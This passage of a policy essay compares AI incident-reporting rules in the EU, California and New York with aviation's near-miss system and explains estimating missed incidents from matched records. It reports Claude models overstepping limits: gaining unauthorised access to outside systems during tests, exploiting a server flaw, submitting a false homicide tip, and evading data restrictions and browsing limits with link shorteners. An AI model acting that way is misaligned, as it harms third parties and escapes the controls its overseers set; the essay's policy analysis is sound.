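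New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same four pieces of information (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it occurred (Fisher Phillips, *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*). The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also approve federal rules as an alternative (Davis Polk). A new office in the department will publish annual reports (*What rules has New York placed on AI*, 2025). How much those reports reveal about individual incidents may depend on rules the office has yet to write.

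| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | August 2026 on paper, but perhaps December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | Serious harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or the environment | The same | Injury from an uncontrolled or tampered-with model, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition of catastrophic risk |
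| Deadline | 15 days, or less for deaths and the worst cases | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authority | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Publication | Authorities protect confidential information and need not publish reports | The same | Anonymised annual summary | Annual public report |

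None of these laws would require a report on the warfarin near miss, because the driver never took the ibuprofen. If the driver had taken it and suffered serious bleeding, Article 55 would probably apply, provided the model counted as a systemic risk and its developer found out. California and New York probably wouldn't require a report even if the driver had died, because a wrong answer isn't a loss of control and one death isn't a catastrophe under their definition.

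California's fines may also be too low. They are capped at $1 million per violation. A fine of about that size would be enough to make the hypothetical carmaker report if it faced a 20% chance of discovery, but a leading AI developer has much more to lose from a scandal.

### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

Anthropic has published accounts of incidents that these laws probably don't cover. These disclosures are a fairly favourable example of what outsiders can learn when a company chooses to tell them.

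On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

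The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, the independent evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

Preparing records for an outsider helped reveal an incident about seven months after it happened. A duty to report known incidents would not have been enough, because Anthropic did not yet know about this one. Only Anthropic could have searched all those transcripts, which is a reason to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them.

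In October Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on less serious behaviour. It describes four kinds of unintended action: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool.

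The Philadelphia tip involved one of those forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July the model filled in a form, indicating that it might have information about a murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its report two days later.

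Anthropic called the impact minimal, which seems fair because nobody acted on the tip. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It also cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

Anthropic's report did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Readers could learn what kinds of mistakes Claude made, but they couldn't check most of the cases with the organisations affected. The Philadelphia case is an exception because the police confirmed it publicly.

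With a 15-day deadline, the news might not have come much sooner. The EU and New York deadlines start when the company learns of an incident or determines that one occurred, so a company that is slow to look for incidents can report them late without breaking the rules.

Some members of Congress wanted fuller answers about the July incidents. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat from Texas, asked in a letter whether Anthropic could confirm that the first three were the only ones, but there were others.

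### Public databases and aviation's confidential reports

Outsiders also collect incident reports themselves. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that opened to the public in 2020. Editors review the submissions and group those about the same event. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in the news. The European Commission wants its own reporting system to align with the OECD's work.

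These collections are valuable because no company can keep an incident out of them, but they depend heavily on what journalists notice. A fake video of a politician makes the news, while a driver who decides not to take a tablet doesn't. If the number of entries doubles, incidents may have become more common, or reporters may have become more interested in AI. The articles also rarely include the full conversation or the exact model version that engineers need.

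Aviation has a better way to collect reports of near misses. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. But pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to a body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

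Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report what went wrong to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people. If it learns about a violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, as long as the mistake was unintentional and the person has no recent violations. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA's analysts read about 100,000 reports a year and send out alerts about urgent hazards.

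AI lacks several of the conditions that make this work:

- **A recipient that can't punish.** The AI Office receives reports and can also seek fines. California sends reports to an emergency agency and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, but it doesn't promise that reports won't lead to penalties.
- **Protection worth having.** A pilot wants to keep a licence. AI engineers don't need one and are more likely to fear their employer. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing AI risks from retaliation, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators get no such protection.
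- **Anonymity.** Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, while only a few companies build the most capable models. A detailed description of a model's behaviour could easily identify its developer.
- **An independent accident investigator.** The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, so confidentiality for near misses doesn't hide disasters. AI has no equivalent with a legal right to the logs.

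The lack of an investigator seems the most serious gap. If lawmakers gave AI companies aviation's confidentiality without an investigator, the companies could describe their worst accidents in private and nobody would publish an independent account. Confidentiality makes more sense for near misses, because it would probably bring out records that nobody currently reports. The contractor who keeps seeing dangerous medical answers could use a confidential reporting system if the law overrode the confidentiality clause in their contract.

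### Matching incidents across separate files

One incident can leave incomplete records in several places. If a driver bled after taking ibuprofen on an AI assistant's advice, the hospital would record the injury but perhaps not the advice, while the developer would have a record of only the advice. Somebody would have to match the two records to learn that the assistant had contributed to the harm.

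Matching can also show how many incidents are missing from every file. Suppose a regulator has 40 incidents from companies and a public database has 30 from the same country and year, with 12 appearing in both. The regulator therefore has 12 of the database's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it has also caught 40% of all incidents, its 40 reports imply a total of 100:

total ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two files contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 appear in neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones they catch the second time.

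The calculation relies on four assumptions. Both files must cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. Whoever compares them must recognise every match. An incident's inclusion in one file must not affect its chance of inclusion in the other. In at least one file, every incident must have had the same chance of inclusion. Even if all four hold, chance alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 65 to 130.

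Real AI incidents will often violate the last two assumptions, because a notorious incident is likely to reach both the regulator and the newspapers. Suppose 8 of the 12 matches were so widely reported that both files were certain to include them. Without those 8, the files have 32 and 22 incidents with 4 in common, which gives an estimate of 176. Adding back the 8 gives 184, nearly twice the original estimate.

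Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the regulator recognised only 9 of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 133. This could easily happen with California's reports, because they don't have to include the model version, and a company's short description may be very different from a newspaper's. A shared incident number, or at least the date, developer, model version and kind of failure, would make matching much easier without naming any victims.

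Anthropic's two searches are a small example. The first found three incidents, and the second found four, including those three. The formula gives a total of four (3 × 4 / 3), which suggests that the searches missed none. But the same company ran both searches and relied on AI to review transcripts, so both could have missed the same kind of incident.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

Companies worry that a report will become evidence against them in court. The Commission says, as act legal notes, that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but an injured person could still rely on the facts in the report. Under US aviation law, courts can't admit the Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although victims can prove the same facts with other evidence. A similar rule for AI would reduce the legal risk of reporting without leaving an injured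 person worse off than if the company had said nothing.

Trade secrets are a weak objection, since an authority can keep them confidential and they rarely cover the basic facts of an incident. A rival couldn't learn how to build the assistant from the date of the ibuprofen answer and the harm it caused. A company may still be tempted to redact too much. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic redacted from a public risk report. Claude reviewed the redacted material, judged it important and concluded that Anthropic could publish it in some form. Claude isn't an independent reviewer, since Anthropic built it, but its conclusion suggests that Anthropic didn't have to redact the whole incident.

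A broad duty could also flood the authorities with reports. If one answer in 200,000 is dangerous and an assistant gives ten million answers a day, its developer would have to file 50 reports daily. NASA's experience suggests that analysts can handle many reports but can't investigate every one. Lawmakers could require individual reports for injuries, and regular totals with a few examples for near misses. Flaws that testers find before anyone is at risk belong in a separate system. Clearer definitions would also help. DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism of the AI Act's vague terms. Such terms could lead cautious companies to report everything and others to report very little.

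The most convincing complaint is that secret reports help only the authorities that receive them. LawAI doubts that reports under SB 53 will have clear consequences, since the public may never see them. California's annual summaries are also slow. If a developer reports a dangerous failure in January 2027, other developers may not learn about it from the state until January 2028.

Some secrecy is worth accepting if it makes companies more candid, but it also makes false or incomplete reports harder to catch. An open letter summarised by Uuk warns that the EU's most demanding rules for advanced AI rely on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Authorities could inspect a random sample of a developer's incident files each year and compare them with its reports. They could also send other developers an anonymised alert within days, as NASA does for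 urgent hazards, and publish the details once the reporting developer has fixed the fault.
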